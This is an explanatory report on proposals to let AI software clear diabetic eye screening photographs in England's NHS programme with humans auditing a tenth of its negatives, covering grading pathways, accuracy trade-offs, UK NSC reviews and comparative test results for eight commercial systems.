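# Letting AI clear diabetic eye screening photographs while people check a sample

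## How diabetic eye screening photographs are graded now

Diabetic eye screening is the regular photographing of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. It aims to find diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels, before it causes sight loss. In England's National Health Service (NHS) Diabetic Eye Screening Programme, trained staff called graders look at every set of photographs, and one grader's reading is enough to clear most normal sets. In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises the four UK governments on screening, received a proposal for software to read the photographs first. People would then see only the photographs the software flags or cannot read, and a random tenth of those it clears.

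### The disease and the screening visit

Years of high blood glucose make the small vessels of the retina leak, become blocked or grow where they should not. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review, describes three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges (microaneurysms) form in the vessel walls and sometimes leak, usually with no effect on sight. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, bleeding and changes to the vessels are more widespread. By the proliferative stage, so many vessels have failed that the retina is short of blood, and the eye responds by growing new ones. These new vessels are fragile and bleed and scar, and the scarring can detach the retina.

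Maculopathy is damage to the macula, the central part of the retina, which people use for reading and other fine vision. Fluid from leaking blood vessels makes the macula swell and blurs central vision. A person can have maculopathy while the rest of the retina shows only mild disease, so graders give each eye separate grades for retinopathy and maculopathy.

Diabetic retinopathy can progress for years without symptoms, and treatment works best in that period. In the UK in 2017, about a third of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some retinopathy, and 12.3% had sight-threatening retinopathy. Blindness from the disease has become rarer since screening began in 2003. In England, certifications of blindness due to diabetic eye disease fell from 1,334 in 2009/10 to 840 in 2018/19, according to *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* (Tandon, 2026). Treatment also improved over that decade, so the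 fall is not all due to screening.

At the visit, a screener tests the person's vision, puts in drops to widen the pupils and takes two photographs of each eye, each covering 45 degrees of the back of the eye. One is centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters. The screener checks that the pictures are clear enough and puts them in a queue for grading. Graders use the vision test result in one of the rules for maculopathy, which counts a microaneurysm close to the centre of the macula only if the person also sees poorly and nothing else explains the poor vision.

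### The grades and what follows from them

Graders use a form to tick the features they see in the photographs, and the grading software turns the ticks into a grade by fixed rules. The table gives the main features from *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, which the NHS updated in December 2025. What happens to the person depends on the eye that needs action more urgently.

| Grade | Typical features | What follows |
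|---|---|---|
| R0, no retinopathy | None | With M0: new photographs in 12 or 24 months |
| R1, background | Any microaneurysm or haemorrhage | With M0: new photographs in 12 months |
| R2, pre-proliferative, lower risk | Eight or more blot haemorrhages, or beaded veins in one quarter of the retina | Surveillance clinic |
| R2, pre-proliferative, higher risk | Beaded veins in two or more quarters, or more than 20 haemorrhages or microaneurysms in every quarter | Routine hospital referral |
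| R3, proliferative, active (R3A) | New vessels, or fresh bleeding in front of the retina | Urgent hospital referral |
| R3, proliferative, stable (R3S) | Laser scars and no new activity | Surveillance clinic |
| M0, no maculopathy | None | The R grade decides |
| M1, maculopathy | Deposits from leaking vessels close to the centre of the macula, or a large group of them within it | Surveillance clinic or hospital |
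| U, ungradable | Photographs too poor to grade | Usually an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye |

R2, R3 and M1 make up referable retinopathy, the disease that screening is meant to find. Surveillance clinics are part of the screening service and photograph people more often, typically every three to six months. Under *NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024*, the programme tracks how many people with R3A it refers within two weeks of the visit, and how many with R2 or M1 it refers within three weeks.

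Everyone else returns to routine screening, which was yearly until October 2023. Now a person with no retinopathy at two visits in a row waits 24 months, according to the *Diabetic eye screening programme overview*, while a person with R1 still returns after 12. The UK NSC's 2026 review also counts R1M0 as a negative result for this purpose, but the programme's own guidance does not. A grader who overlooks referable disease may now leave a patient unscreened for two years, and even the small difference between R0 and R1 affects how soon a person returns. Local services therefore had to show they could detect early background retinopathy accurately before moving to the longer interval.

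### Who looks at each set of photographs

A primary grader looks at every set of photographs. If they are adequate and show no retinopathy, maculopathy or other eye disease, that one reading can be final, and the person gets a letter and a date for the next visit.

Sets of photographs with a primary grade of R1, R2 or M1 go to a secondary grader. In the flowchart in NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening*, sets with proliferative disease, ungradable photographs or signs of other eye conditions go straight to a referral outcome grader. This is an ophthalmologist or senior grader who decides whether the patient goes to the surveillance clinic or the hospital.

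The secondary grader does not know the primary grader's decision (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025, *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*). The blinding is probably weaker than it sounds, since secondary graders know that a colleague saw disease in most of the photographs in their queue. If the two graders agree on R0 or R1, the person returns to routine screening. If they agree on R2 or M1, the photographs go to the referral outcome grader. If they disagree, an arbitration grader, who can see both earlier grades, decides the grade. Some local services do not arbitrate between R0 and R1, since neither leads to a referral.

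The secondary grader also receives at least 10% of the photograph sets in which the primary grader found nothing (graded R0M0), picked at random by the grading software. PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015) describes this as a way to make sure that graders are not missing referable disease. (PHE was Public Health England, the agency then in charge.) The sample mainly shows a service which of its graders overlook disease, though it also gives any missed case that falls within it a second chance of being found. Taylor and Widdowson (2015), in *The management of grading quality*, advise that the two graders should agree on more than 90% of the sample, and that a service should sample more than 10% of these sets from trainees or anyone whose work causes concern. The person in charge of grading at each local service must audit the sample, preferably every quarter.

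This means that no second reader checks up to 90% of the photographs that a primary grader calls normal. According to guidance on differences in grading outcomes, *Diabetic eye screening* (updated 2023), the share of people with a result of R0M0 ranged from 58% to 82% across local services in 2016/17, for reasons nobody had established. Nine tenths of those figures is 52% and 74%, so roughly half to three quarters of everyone screened depends on one grader. For these people, software would replace only one human reading.

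Later checks are possible but slow. Services can look for people who came in with symptoms within a year of a clear result. Taylor and Widdowson recommend this but warn that the numbers are very small, so it is hard to judge the scale of a problem from them.

### How to measure a reader's accuracy

The same measures apply to human graders and software. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the grader or software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the grader or software clears. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not.

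Suppose 10,000 people come for screening, 300 of them have referable retinopathy, and the reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The 300 are 3% of those screened, which is close to the share the English programme referred to hospital in 2017–18.

| | Has referable retinopathy | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags | 255 | 1,940 | 2,195 |
| Reader clears | 45 | 7,760 | 7,805 |
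| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 255 out of 2,195, or about 12%. Most alarms are false because so few people have the disease. The negative predictive value is 7,760 out of 7,805, or 99.4%, even though 45 of the 300 people with the disease were missed. A reader who cleared everybody without opening a photograph would have a negative predictive value of 97% and a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity is therefore more useful for judging a proposal that depends on which photographs are safe to clear.

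Most software that grades these photographs gives each set a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as disease. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, so the software catches more disease, but it also lowers specificity, so more healthy people's photographs are sent to a human. Researchers often plot the results for all possible thresholds as a curve, but a screening service has to use one threshold. Macdonald and colleagues argue that accuracy at that threshold, rather than across the whole curve, should inform the decision to use the software.

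A reader's measured accuracy can also depend heavily on what counts as disease and whether all errors are weighted equally. Sensitivity for any retinopathy, including R1, can differ widely from the same reader's sensitivity for referable retinopathy. Mistaking R0 for R1 is unlikely to hurt anyone, while mistaking R3 for R0 can leave someone blind, and a single percentage doesn't show which error occurred. Macdonald and colleagues therefore want studies to publish the full table of true grades against assigned grades.

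### The standards human graders have to meet

Graders take an online test of 20 cases each month and must complete at least ten a year. The system calculates each grader's sensitivity and specificity for referable disease. A sensitivity of 85% or less, or a specificity of 80% or less, brings an amber flag, and the grader can continue with support from the grading lead. A sensitivity of 80% or less brings a red flag, and the service should then take the grader off unsupervised work until a review and retraining are complete. Taylor and Widdowson report that the limits were based on the results of 1,200 graders in 140,000 tests and were meant to identify people who did unusually badly. Only four graders fell in the red zone in the national results in PHE Screening's *How we're getting it right for testing and training* (2017).

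To stay in practice, most graders must also see at least 1,000 patients' sets of photographs a year. Working optometrists must see at least 500 and make up the difference with online test cases.

A good test score is only limited evidence of how well someone grades in daily work. The test uses only cases on which three expert graders all agreed, which leaves out many of the hard ones. Disease is also far more common in the test than in ordinary work. Taylor and Widdowson calculated that 191 cases a year would be enough to detect nine in ten inadequate graders, assuming that 40% of the cases were referable. At the 3% of the worked example, 191 ordinary sets would contain about six referable cases, too few to judge a grader by. Graders also know that they are taking a test. Public Health England's guidance on taking part, *Diabetic eye screening*, states clearly that the results do not measure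 live grading. The 85% and 80% limits are therefore minimums for performance under test conditions, not measures of the English programme's accuracy or a fair standard for software tested on ordinary photographs.

### The workload, and software that could take some of it

Tandon reports that the English programme invited 2.70 million people in 2017–18 and screened 2.23 million, leading to 8,782 urgent and 54,893 routine hospital referrals. The UK NSC's 2026 review gives a later count of just over a million people screened in 2020/21, but that was a pandemic year and a poor guide to normal demand. Tandon puts the number of photographs at almost 13 million a year, and people grade all of them.

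The number of adults with diabetes in the UK tripled from 1.5 million in 2000 to 4.5 million in 2024. The forecast for 2050 is 4.9 million, so on these figures the steepest part of the rise may be over, but services still need enough staff for the current number of patients. *Diabetic eye screening intervals extended for people at lowest risk* gives freeing capacity as one of two reasons for the two-year interval. The longer interval removes mostly normal photographs from the queue, the same ones software would clear, so any estimate of savings that assumes yearly screening for everyone is probably too high.

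The software, an automated retinal image analysis system (ARIAS), classifies the photographs from one visit as disease, no disease or ungradable. It does not diagnose anyone or choose a treatment. Macdonald and colleagues explain that when the software filters photographs before the primary grader sees them, "disease" usually means anything other than R0M0, so even a single microaneurysm should send the set to a person.

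Older systems follow hand-written rules. Programmers choose which features matter, such as microaneurysms, and write code that looks for them and classifies the photographs by what it finds. Macdonald and colleagues place the software Scotland has used since 2011 in this group, although the UK NSC's review describes it as machine learning.

Most newer systems instead learn from a large number of photographs that have already been graded. The program adjusts itself until its answers match those grades, without being told what a microaneurysm is. Macdonald and colleagues judge that these systems perform better than the older ones, but their workings are harder to explain. Their performance also depends on the photographs they learned from. Testing a system on pictures from the same collection can make it look much better than it is, so the UK NSC's reviewers prefer tests on photographs from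 other clinics, with different cameras and staff. Manufacturers also update most of these products regularly, and an update can change the algorithm, so a service may be running a different version from the one researchers tested.

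## The proposal to let software grade first and people check a tenth of its negatives

Under the proposal, an ARIAS would replace the primary grader, and the rest of the English grading pathway would stay much as it is. A secondary grader would read the sets that the software classes as disease or cannot read, plus a random 10% of the AI-negatives, which are the sets it classes as needing no human grading. The people whose sets make up the other 90% would return to routine screening without anyone having looked at their photographs.

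The UK National Screening Committee first received this proposal in 2019. According to the committee's 2021 evidence review, it came from the research group that had already costed the idea in a 2016 study, whose first author was Adnan Tufail of Moorfields Eye Hospital. The committee received the topic again in 2024 through its open call. The argument both times was that software would reduce the need for human graders, and so the cost of the programme.

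### Three sets of photographs on their way through

Today, when a woman has no retinopathy, a primary grader opens her photographs and finds nothing, and nine times out of ten the grading ends there. Under the proposal, the software would return a result, typically in less than ten seconds according to Macdonald and colleagues, and nine times out of ten the grading would end there. If her photographs fell into the audit sample, a secondary grader would check them and agree, and she would get the same letter. If the software wrongly flagged her, a secondary grader could still clear her, so a false alarm would usually add one human reading without affecting her.

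After two clear results in a row, she would wait two years for her next photographs. If a new random tenth is drawn each time, there is an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that no person would have seen the photographs behind either result.

Two people now independently read the photographs of a man with pre-proliferative retinopathy (grade R2), and an arbitration grader decides if they disagree. Under the proposal, the secondary grader would be the first person to see the photographs. If that grader found referable disease, the photographs would go to the referral outcome grader. If not, the man would return to routine screening, at least in the simplified flowchart that Macdonald and colleagues give. That flowchart includes arbitration only when the secondary grader finds referable disease after the software returned a negative, which can happen only in the audit sample. The man's photographs would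 therefore lose one of their two human readings, and if the secondary grader missed his disease, there would be no second reader to catch the mistake.

Software that gave a full grade could restore some of this protection. Macdonald and colleagues allow for an ARIAS that assigns R0 to R3 as a human grader does, and a service could then treat an R2 from the software and an R1 from the grader as a disagreement. A full grade would also help identify urgent cases, which primary graders now send straight to the referral outcome grader. Software that reported only "disease" would leave a set with new vessels in the same queue as sets with a single microaneurysm, unless the service had another way to find it quickly.

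If the software missed the man's disease altogether, there would be a one in ten chance that a person would check his photographs. If no one did, he would not be photographed again for one or two years.

The third set belongs to someone whose cataract has blurred the pictures. A primary grader would now mark it ungradable. Under the proposal, the software would flag it as unreadable, and a secondary grader would look at it before any slit lamp examination. The danger is that the software grades an unreadable set as negative. In a test at three English centres, EyeArt v2.1, a commercial ARIAS, identified 89.4% of the sets that human graders had called ungradable, according to the UK National Screening Committee's 2021 review.

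Some photographs show no diabetic damage but do show another eye disease. Primary graders now pass these on when they notice them. If people checked only a tenth of the AI's negatives, finding most of these other diseases would depend on software built to detect diabetic damage. Experts who responded to the committee's 2021 consultation disagreed about whether this should count. Macdonald and colleagues argue that it should not, because the programme's stated purpose is to find diabetic eye disease and the programme tells people to keep having ordinary eye checks.

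### The filter role, and two meanings of "negative"

The software could instead filter image sets before the primary grader sees them. It would clear the same sets, but everything it flagged, plus the audit sample, would go to a primary grader and then through the existing human pathway. The man with R2 would keep both of his human readings. Patients whose disease the software missed would be no safer, because in either role people check only a sample of the sets it clears.

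The workload and the risk also depend on what the software has to rule out before it calls a set of photographs negative. It can clear only people with no disease (R0M0), or it can also clear people with background retinopathy (R1M0), which is not referable.

The table shows the number of human readings for a hypothetical 10,000 people screened, of whom 7,000 have no disease, 2,700 have background retinopathy and 300 have referable disease. It leaves out arbitration and referral decisions. The figures assume that the software and graders make no mistakes, every photograph is readable, all sets of photographs showing disease go to a secondary grader, and a tenth of the primary graders' own negatives still get a second reading.

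| Arrangement | Primary readings | Secondary readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, as now | 10,000 | 3,700 | 13,700 |
| Software replaces primary grader; negative = no disease | 0 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Software filters; negative = no disease | 3,700 | 3,070 | 6,770 |
| Software replaces primary grader; negative = no referable disease | 0 | 1,270 | 1,270 |
| Software filters; negative = no referable disease | 1,270 | 640 | 1,910 |

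Clearing people with no disease accounts for most of the reduction in readings. In the replacement role, it removes 10,000 readings, and also clearing people with background retinopathy removes only another 2,430.

Defining negative as no referable disease saves more, but it makes it easier for the software to clear someone with referable retinopathy by mistake, because it only has to grade moderate damage as mild. If negative means no disease, the software has to miss every sign of damage in an eye, and eyes with referable retinopathy often have a lot. The service would also lose information it needs, because a result of only "not referable" would not show whether to recall someone after 12 months or 24.

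The UK National Screening Committee's *Major programme modification* (2021) includes the responses to its consultation, of which there were only six. The respondents unanimously wanted the software used to separate disease from no disease. One of them, Peter Scanlon, the English programme's clinical lead, thought graders should look at every set with any retinopathy. A medical statistician pointed out that no evaluation had examined what happens when software misses R1 and the person then waits two years.

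The 2019 proposal used the terms "low-risk" and "high-risk", and respondents complained that the review had not defined them. The committee replied that there was too little evidence to compare the two thresholds. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review still defines low risk in a way that allows either threshold, but where it describes how the software would work in practice, the software clears only "no disease". That is the more cautious reading and probably the one to assume.

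Real software also flags many healthy people, which affects the choice between the two roles. Suppose it wrongly flagged three in ten of the 7,000 normal sets in the example. In the replacement role, this would raise the number of secondary readings from 3,700 to 5,590. In the filter role, primary graders would deal with nearly all of the false alarms, and secondary readings would rise only from 3,070 to 3,259. The 2026 reviewers found three systems about as sensitive as human graders for referable disease but less specific, and thought this made them better suited to filtering. But Tufail's 2016 study had found both roles cheaper than human grading, with replacement slightly better value.

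### What the 10% sample is for

Today's 10% sample checks the work of many different graders. One may overlook faint new vessels and another may be careless late in the afternoon, but each grader's mistakes affect only the sets they read. A person whose disease one grader missed may well get a different grader at the next visit.

Under the proposal, the sample would check a single system. If that system tended to miss a certain kind of damage, it would miss it in every clinic that used the system. It could also miss the same person's damage again a year later, because the damage might still look much the same. This would weaken the protection people get from repeated screening, which comes partly from readings differing from one visit to the next.

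The UK National Screening Committee's 2021 review includes a good example of a repeated error. In a Dutch study from 2019, the system IDx-DR missed 13 people with referable disease. All 13 had an isolated haemorrhage or cotton wool spot (a pale patch on the retina) and no microaneurysms. A group of human graders would be unlikely to miss only cases this similar.

Software can also fail because photographs differ from the ones it normally handles. Scotland, which takes only one photograph of each eye, uses software called iGradingM. When Tufail's group tried it on English photographs, it could not read the ones centred on the optic disc. An earlier study had got good results with English-style photographs, and Tufail's group thought this might be because the earlier researchers had processed the images differently beforehand. A failure to read a photograph is easy to notice, but if the software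 had cleared those photographs, only the human sample or a later diagnosis would have revealed the problem.

Checking one system has advantages too. If all services ran the same version of the software at the same threshold, they could pool their samples, because every image set would be evidence about the same reader. Once someone found a fault, the manufacturer could correct it everywhere, which nobody can do with several hundred graders. But local services now audit their own samples, and a fault that causes one or two missed cases in each service might look like chance until someone combined the results.

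The 10% figure comes from the human pathway, where it applies to graders who have passed tests and can be compared with colleagues. Neither the 2026 review nor Macdonald and colleagues derive it from the number of missed cases a service would need to detect. Both suggest that a service could raise it for software, at least at first, much as services check more of a trainee's work. In the worked example with perfect software, raising it from 10% to 20% would add 700 readings per 10,000 people screened. Both sources also recommend studying disagreements between software and graders to learn what kind of errors the software makes.

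The medical statistician who responded in 2021 suggested instead using the software to benchmark human graders and local services. Services differ, for unexplained reasons, in how many people they grade R0M0. One system reading photographs from every service would give a common point of comparison, though its errors might vary with the cameras and patients. Benchmarking would save no grading time, which may be why the proposal does not include it.

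### What the committee has decided

The UK NSC judges screening programmes against 20 criteria. Reviewers at the University of Exeter assessed the 2019 proposal against five of them, and the 2026 reviewers reassessed four of those five.

| What the criterion requires | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: a safe, validated test with an agreed cut-off | Met | Met for some systems |
| 11: good trials showing that screening reduces illness or death | Not met | Not met |
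| 12: acceptable to the public and health professionals | Not met | Not assessed |
| 14: value for money | Not met | Not met |

In its 2021 mark for criterion 5, the committee accepted that a suitable cut-off had been "defined and agreed". That is hard to reconcile with its reply to the consultation, which said it lacked the evidence to choose between "no disease" and "no referable disease" as the cut-off.

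Later accounts of the 2021 verdict differ. Macdonald and colleagues write that the reviewers found enough evidence to consider certain systems safe and better value than human grading, and wanted more work on social and ethical questions. The UK National Screening Committee, announcing its latest consultation in *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026), writes that the same reviewers found the evidence insufficient for widespread use.

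Both accounts have a basis in the UK National Screening Committee's 2021 review. It describes one product, EyeArt v2.1, as "safe and cost-effective" in either role, but also calls for an implementation study of how the software works with other NHS systems, how it affects human behaviour and whether staff and patients accept it. As a precaution, the reviewers wanted the software to begin by clearing only people with no disease. Their plain-language summary is more tentative, saying that EyeArt "may be safe" and that the English programme needs further research before it adopts AI.

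The evidence for the favourable half is limited. No study had used the software in the full English pathway, so the judgement of safety rested on how well it read photographs by itself. The UK cost studies in the review covered two other products and an older version of the software, EyeArt v1. They also needed updating to account for two-year screening intervals and for health effects that take more than a year to appear.

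The committee asked for more research on accuracy, clinical effects and cost before making a decision. It agreed that systems with acceptable accuracy should go into a staged implementation study with a clear end date. A separate briefing from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, covers EyeArt and two other systems. It suggests that they could reduce the staff needed for grading, but includes a note from the UK NSC that the briefing is not a recommendation to use them in screening.

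The committee had also asked for guidance on the evidence it would need, which Macdonald and colleagues published in April 2025. They want large tests on stored photographs first, then studies inside the working service, and they want the committee to judge the pathway as a whole. They also argue that decisions should depend on what happens to patients, not on accuracy figures alone. The field is small, and Tufail, whose group made the original proposal, also co-wrote this guidance.

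A target product profile followed later in 2025. This is a list of what a product must do before a health service will consider buying it. Its developers used a Delphi process, in which a panel answers successive rounds of questions until it reaches enough agreement. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review lists the essential requirements:

- sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy at least equal to the current state of the art
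- clinical outcomes at least as good as those of the existing pathway
- adequate accuracy across age, gender, ethnicity and type of diabetes
- value for money
- support for the English programme's service and quality standards
- compliance with UK rules on medical devices, including surveillance after sale, data governance and cybersecurity

The sensitivity requirement could become harder to meet as competing products improve. The present evidence falls furthest short of the requirement on clinical outcomes, because a test on stored photographs cannot show what happens to patients afterwards.

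In March 2026 the committee's new reviewers concluded that there was enough evidence for an in-service evaluation (a test inside the running programme) in either role, but not for adoption. No study had placed an ARIAS before human secondary and arbitration graders, as the proposal would, and compared the final grades with those of the all-human pathway. The reviewers also found no UK study of value for money published since 2020. Their main advice is close to what the committee accepted in 2021, although the evidence on accuracy has improved since then, with newer systems and a large London study that compared results by ethnicity and age.

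The committee consulted on the review from May to 3 August 2026 and said it would consider the responses before updating its recommendation. It had not published an update by early December 2026, so it still does not recommend automated grading in the UK's diabetic eye screening programmes, although Scotland already uses it.

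## Tests on stored photographs: what the software misses

Researchers test the software by running it on stored photographs that human graders have already read and comparing the results. Such a test cannot affect anyone's care, and it can cover enough visits to include hundreds of cases of rare, severe disease. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers relied most on one such test when they judged in 2026 that some systems were accurate enough to try in the English programme. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), ran eight commercial systems on two years of photographs from North East London.

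### Eight systems, one set of photographs

The researchers invited 25 companies whose products appeared to have a CE mark, which shows that a medical device meets European rules. Eight took part. Google and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, were among the 17 that did not. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some companies stayed away because they feared poor results, so the products tested may be better than the typical product on sale.

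The photographs came from all 202,886 visits to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022. There were about 1.2 million of them, from 126,365 people. The area is among the most deprived and most ethnically mixed in the country. South Asian people made 39% of the visits, White people 32% and Black people 17%. All eight systems ran on the same secure computers, and the companies never saw the human grades. None of the systems had been trained on this programme's photographs, although one of the companies, NEC, supplies the programme's record-keeping software. Adnan Tufail, whose group first proposed putting software into the English pathway, co-wrote the paper. The team declared no commercial interest in any of the systems.

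The researchers treated the final human grade for the worse eye as the right answer, or reference standard. Of the 201,438 visits with complete records, 131,669 showed no disease (R0M0), 39,668 showed background retinopathy (R1M0) and 24,479 showed referable disease. Graders had called the other 5,622 ungradable. A result counted as positive if the system flagged any disease or could not read the photographs.

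In the table, the columns from "Referable" to "R3" show what percentage of visits with that disease each system flagged. Specificity is for referable disease, and the last column shows what percentage of all visits the system cleared. R1M1 is background retinopathy with maculopathy, the mildest form of referable disease.

| System | Referable | R1M1 | R2 | R3 | Specificity | All visits cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
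| NEC | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 26.5 |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 60.2 | 51.5 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8 | 94.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 39.9 | 35.1 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 56.0 | 50.2 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 83.5 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 80.9 | 71.7 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 79.9 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 86.5 | 77.2 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 75.4 | 67.3 |

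Referable disease was unusually common in this collection, at 12.5% of the visits that people could grade. *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) tested one system on an earlier sample of 10,000 visits to the same programme, where the figure was about 5.5%. The rate is probably higher in Rudnicka's collection partly because it includes surveillance clinics, where people with known disease return every few months. Known disease may be easier or harder for software to detect than disease that has just appeared, so sensitivities could differ somewhat in routine screening alone.

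### Systems that miss little also clear little

Systems that missed less referable disease tended to clear fewer visits. The three that missed least cleared between 27% and 52% of visits, while the other five missed at least a tenth of the disease and cleared between 50% and 77%. Some products are still better than others. EyeArt missed almost as little as NEC and cleared nearly twice as many visits. EyeCheckup AI missed more than EyeArt and cleared fewer visits, so on these figures a service would have no reason to prefer it to EyeArt.

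Claims about saved work are easy to misread. A 2026 review article in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists, estimates that the "best-performing" system would take 1.7 million visits a year out of England's grading queue and the worst 572,000. But the "best-performing" system, MONA, missed about one in six visits with referable disease, while the worst by this measure, NEC, missed the fewest.

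The specificity column also needs careful reading, because it counts a flag on background retinopathy (R1) as an error. If the software may clear only people with no disease, that flag is correct, and the useful figures are the share of R0M0 visits that a system clears and the share of R1M0 visits that it flags. EyeArt cleared 73.6% of the R0M0 visits and flagged 84.5% of the R1M0 ones. MONA cleared 95.7% of the R0M0 visits but flagged only 44.1% of the R1M0 ones, so it cleared about 22,000 visits by people who had background retinopathy. Two such results in a row could move a person to screening every two years.

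The minimum test scores for human graders, 85% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, don't help in choosing between these systems. Only Remidio meets both, and it missed 13% of referable disease. EyeArt missed less than 2% but falls short on specificity.

### Which cases the systems missed

R1M1 accounts for three quarters of the referable visits and nearly all the misses. MONA cleared roughly 3,870 visits with referable disease, and about 3,740 of them were R1M1. Eyes graded R1M1 have little damage overall, and human graders often disagree about mild maculopathy, so the final human grade may have been too high in some of the misses.

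Most of these people did not need treatment at once. Rudnicka and colleagues looked at what the programme had done with 18,887 people who had referable disease and good vision. Depending on the system, the software cleared 5 to 24 people whom the programme had referred urgently to hospital, and 6 to 56 whom it had referred less urgently. Most of the others whom the software cleared had gone to a clinic for new photographs after one, three or six months. If the software's decisions had stood, they would have waited one or two years. The harm from that delay depends on how fast their maculopathy gets worse, which a study of single visits cannot measure.

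The systems missed fewer cases of proliferative disease (R3), but these misses are more worrying. Out of 1,978 visits with R3, NEC cleared about 10, EyeArt about 12 and OphtAI about 83. Every system did worse on R3 without maculopathy. MONA, for example, flagged 93.1% of these cases, compared with 99.5% of those with maculopathy. This may be partly because R3 includes eyes with old laser scars and no active disease, which can have few of the usual signs of damage.

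Heydon and colleagues tested an older version of EyeArt, v2.1, on 30,405 visits to three English programmes, and it flagged all 462 cases of R2 and R3. This result was behind much of the optimism in 2021. In the larger London collection, EyeArt v3.0.0 cleared about 20 of 5,859 such cases. The difference could be due to chance, because if v2.1 had missed cases at the same rate, there would still have been about a one in five chance of seeing no misses among 462. Even when software flags every one of a few hundred cases, its true miss rate could be high enough to matter in a national programme.

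Results in Heydon's study varied between screening programmes. EyeArt v2.1 cleared 16% of the visits with background retinopathy (R1) in Gloucestershire, 8% in North East London and 7% in South East London. The programmes had different cameras, patients and human graders, and a team that graded eyes as R1 more readily would make the software look less sensitive.

### Thresholds and unreadable photographs

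Products perform differently partly because their makers set different thresholds for a positive result. A Danish study in the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review tested RetinaLyze, software that counts red lesions in the photographs. With a threshold of one lesion, it detected 96.8% of people with any retinopathy and cleared 51.7% of those without. With a threshold of three, it detected 84.9% and cleared 89.9%.

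Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at a diabetes centre in north-east Germany, described in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*. They used RetCAD, which gives each eye a score from 0 to 5. The manufacturer treats a score of 2 or more as moderate disease, which is roughly the level at which patients are referred.

| RetCAD threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
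|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 79 | 83 |
| 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 35 | 234 |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 17 | 418 |

At the lowest threshold, the software found 62 more people with referable disease than at the highest, but it also produced 335 more false alarms, more than five for each extra case. Whether the extra cases justify the false alarms depends on what happens after a false alarm. In the English pathway it would usually mean one more human reading, which is a small burden compared with a missed case. In the German scenario it meant an appointment with an ophthalmologist.

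Poschkamp and colleagues used the same patients to choose the lower thresholds and to test them, so their results probably overstate accuracy a little. But they are right that a manufacturer's threshold may not suit a particular service. In London, six of the eight systems came with a second approved threshold meant for more severe disease. Using it reduced both false alarms and the detection of referable disease, although some systems still flagged nearly all R2 and R3.

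Unreadable photographs can change the results just as much. The German team took pictures without widening the pupils, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 438 of the 1,716 patients. Another 133 had no photographs or too few. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% on the patients it could analyse. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 52.7% across all patients by counting everyone without a result as undetected. A sensible service would send those people to a doctor, so 94% of the 313 patients with referable disease would be seen and only 18 would be missed. However, 900 of the 1,716 patients would need an examination.

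Many studies avoid the problem by removing poor pictures first, so their results apply only to patients whose pictures the software can read. Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, left out 107 patients for this reason and tested the same two products on the other 758. IDx-DR detected 99.3% of the referable disease. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* excluded 209 of its 1,350 patients because IDx-DR could not analyse their pictures.

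English programmes use drops, and human graders in North East London called only 2.8% of visits ungradable. Rudnicka and colleagues publish each system's sensitivity with and without these visits, from which one can calculate how many of them each system flagged. EyeArt flagged about 96%, NEC about 84% and Remidio about half. MONA flagged only 36%, so it cleared about 3,600 visits whose photographs a person had found too poor to grade. Software may sometimes be able to read a photograph that a grader cannot. But a cataract can hide disease from both, and a patient whom the software clears would not get the slit lamp examination that normally follows an ungradable result.

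### Results by ethnicity and age

Retinas differ in pigment, and researchers worried that systems trained mainly on White people's photographs would do worse on other people's. Rudnicka and colleagues planned the size of their study around this question. For R2 and R3, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The differences were larger for R1M1, and they affect the figures for referable disease as a whole. The table gives the percentage of visits with referable disease that each system flagged.

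| System | White | Black | South Asian | Under 30 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.8 | 97.9 |
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 96.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 93.7 |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 97.3 | 85.2 |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 79.4 | 88.9 |
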